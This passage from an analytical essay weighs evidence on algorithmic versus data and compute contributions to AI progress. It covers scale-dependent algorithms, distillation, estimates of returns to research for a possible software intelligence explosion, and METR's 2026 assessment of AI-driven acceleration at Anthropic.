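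All of these multipliers require that the older method can reach the same result with enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the multiplier may not exist if the older method's performance levels off below that result. For example, a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR however much compute it is given, so no finite multiplier can measure the benefit of adding a second layer. Critics of scaling who expect a breakthrough usually mean a change of this kind, one that achieves what the older method could not at any scale. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore cannot show whether the field needs such a breakthrough.

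### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of the compute to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the estimated advantage. In the rough calculation above, an advantage that doubled with each tenfold increase in compute would be 1,600-fold at 10²³ FLOP, while one that tripled would be 41,000-fold.

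The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. The group used a plain one-layer LSTM and left out versions developed after 2018. They acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change how it grows. Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the slope of a scaling law, though one on speech found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

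In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of published work and some small experiments. Three changes that help at any model size together cut the compute needed by a 165-million-parameter GPT-2-style model by a factor of about 3.5. He cites gains of 10 to 50 times from the transformer at large scale. However, he did not test the large-scale changes at several sizes, so his classification of them rests on the survey.

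Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the effect of scale could be larger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. It cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts designs, which found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, with the gain still growing in both. It also estimates that if the largest training run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP since 2017, efficiency would have risen 155-fold by 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of that smaller gain would still have come from the transformer.

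Growth in compute cannot explain all recent progress, though. According to the Epoch AI post, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and better data is the more likely reason.

### Better data as a rival explanation

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data. According to the Epoch AI post's summary of his evidence, developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily filtered text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

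Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a more direct test that combined model designs from different years with datasets from different years. The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with most of the improvements made since GPT-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to a much larger collection from 2025 that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. Most of the improvement came from the newer data. Dwarkesh nevertheless calls it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

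This result is compatible with Gundlach's, although the two seem to point to different causes. GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both transformers, so the largest change in Gundlach's account, the switch to transformers, came before the first model tested. Gundlach's figure for later changes to the architecture is only 1.33. Together, the two studies suggest that the transformer made a very large difference as compute grew, most refinements since then contributed little to training efficiency, and better data contributed a good deal.

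Data's contribution is still uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best new dataset was about ten times as efficient as older ones, but most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Forethought cites another study in which filtering out poorer text helped small training runs but hurt large ones, because a model with enough compute can learn something from that text. Beren sees signs that algorithms themselves have recently begun to matter more, such as reinforcement learning, a new optimiser and larger changes to architecture. But he adds that reinforcement learning also depended on better pretrained models, and so partly on data.

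Gains from better data do not clearly support either side of the dispute. A curated dataset can improve a model even when it is smaller than the one it replaces and the learning algorithm stays the same. But critics who say that models learn only what their data covers would expect this kind of gain.

### Catching up with less compute

Developers with far less compute have stayed close to the leaders. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

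Fast algorithmic progress partly explains how developers with less compute stay close to the leader. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and everyone learns the new methods, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is a year behind. If it improves threefold a year, the developer is about two years behind. To be only a few months behind, the developer would need even faster algorithmic progress or some other help.

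Some of the measured gains in efficiency may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the training compute. Studies of efficiency normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so distillation looks like algorithmic progress. It is progress only for developers who are behind, because someone must first use the full amount of compute to train the stronger model.

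According to the Epoch AI post, distillation was likely part of DeepSeek's success, though others think it explains less of the general catch-up by Chinese developers. Josephson instead credits DeepSeek's improvements to attention, its mixture-of-experts design and its less precise arithmetic. He also says the most important of these improvements work best at large scale. Such methods should favour whoever has the most compute, so the short lag is easier to explain if copying or good data also helped.

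### Whether scarce compute would stop AI from speeding up its own development

Because software can change in a day while chips take years to plan and build, some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms and use them to become better researchers, on roughly the same chips. In the usual models, whether this happens depends on r, the returns to research. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, and the process speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

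Forecasters estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6, and progress should accelerate. But if half of the growth in efficiency came from making training runs larger, r would be about 0.8 with compute held constant, and progress would slow.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the worst case with a model in which better algorithms raise performance only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that model, an automated laboratory could discover a century's worth of algorithms at once, but most of them would make no difference until it had more chips.

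Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model added AI research to Cotra's framework, thinks the problem is real but small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, published on 26 November, argues that AI companies probably compare their new methods with recent ones every few months, when compute has not grown much, and not with methods from a decade earlier. He gives an example with invented numbers:

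1. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the measured gain is about 3.3.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company tests the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP. The old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, so the corrected gain is 2.5.

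On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the gain. An r of 1.6 would fall to 1.2 and still be above the threshold of 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9. Existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so even a correction of this size could change the forecast. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and Davidson asks the companies to publish them.

His calculation concerns the value of an algorithm once researchers have it, but they also need compute to find it. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory. Google's researchers could have dismissed it in 2019 because memory was not a problem in the small models of the time. The Epoch AI post quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate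 from smaller experiments. Josephson accepts this but replies that an experiment on hundreds of modern chips is small only compared with a full training run.

Forethought's notes point out that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, we can infer little from past experience about how many remain to be found at the next scale. AI researchers who began work at a much larger scale than today's might find many algorithms that are useless now.

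Better data may also help get round the shortage of chips, for example if AI systems can write better practice problems for reinforcement learning. The Epoch AI post argues that limits on compute make an intelligence explosion less likely than it seemed, but still too likely to dismiss. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because scarce compute would probably slow the process, but no published measurement shows that it would stop it.

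### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about AI's effect on real AI research comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to passages from METR's 5 November report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

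The Indian Express also quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with high uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and 1.9 times with it.

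The finding is that something other than faster growth in training compute made the difference, but the published version does not show how much came from better algorithms and how much from better data. Compute may still have mattered, since training compute could have kept growing at its usual rate and the AI assistants themselves use inference compute.

Most of the help came from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that systems working on their own would soon contribute more. Anthropic's employees thought the effect on their own work was much larger. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight because people had answered quickly and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey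 in May because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging their own productivity.

Other measured gains are also smaller for overall progress than for individual tasks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that researchers became at least twice as productive, provided the code was of the same quality. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

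Outsiders cannot check the main result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and Infobae reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of its conclusions, but he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

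METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, counting uncertainty that the benchmark figures leave out. It also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models may have improved faster than on other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look fast. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR believes Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

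The result also depends on models the public has never used. Zvi accepts METR's conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but he concedes that the public models alone would support a different account, with one jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no lasting change in speed. He adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. A temporary jump would not be unusual. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found both a jump and a trend two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

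Even a lasting twofold speed-up would not prove that AI research can sustain itself, because a feedback loop too weak for that can still raise the pace for a while before it levels off. Naam estimated that the loop was five to ten times too weak for each improvement to lead to a larger one. METR looked for shortages of algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months and saw no evidence of a serious one. But it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the work and has little confidence in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.
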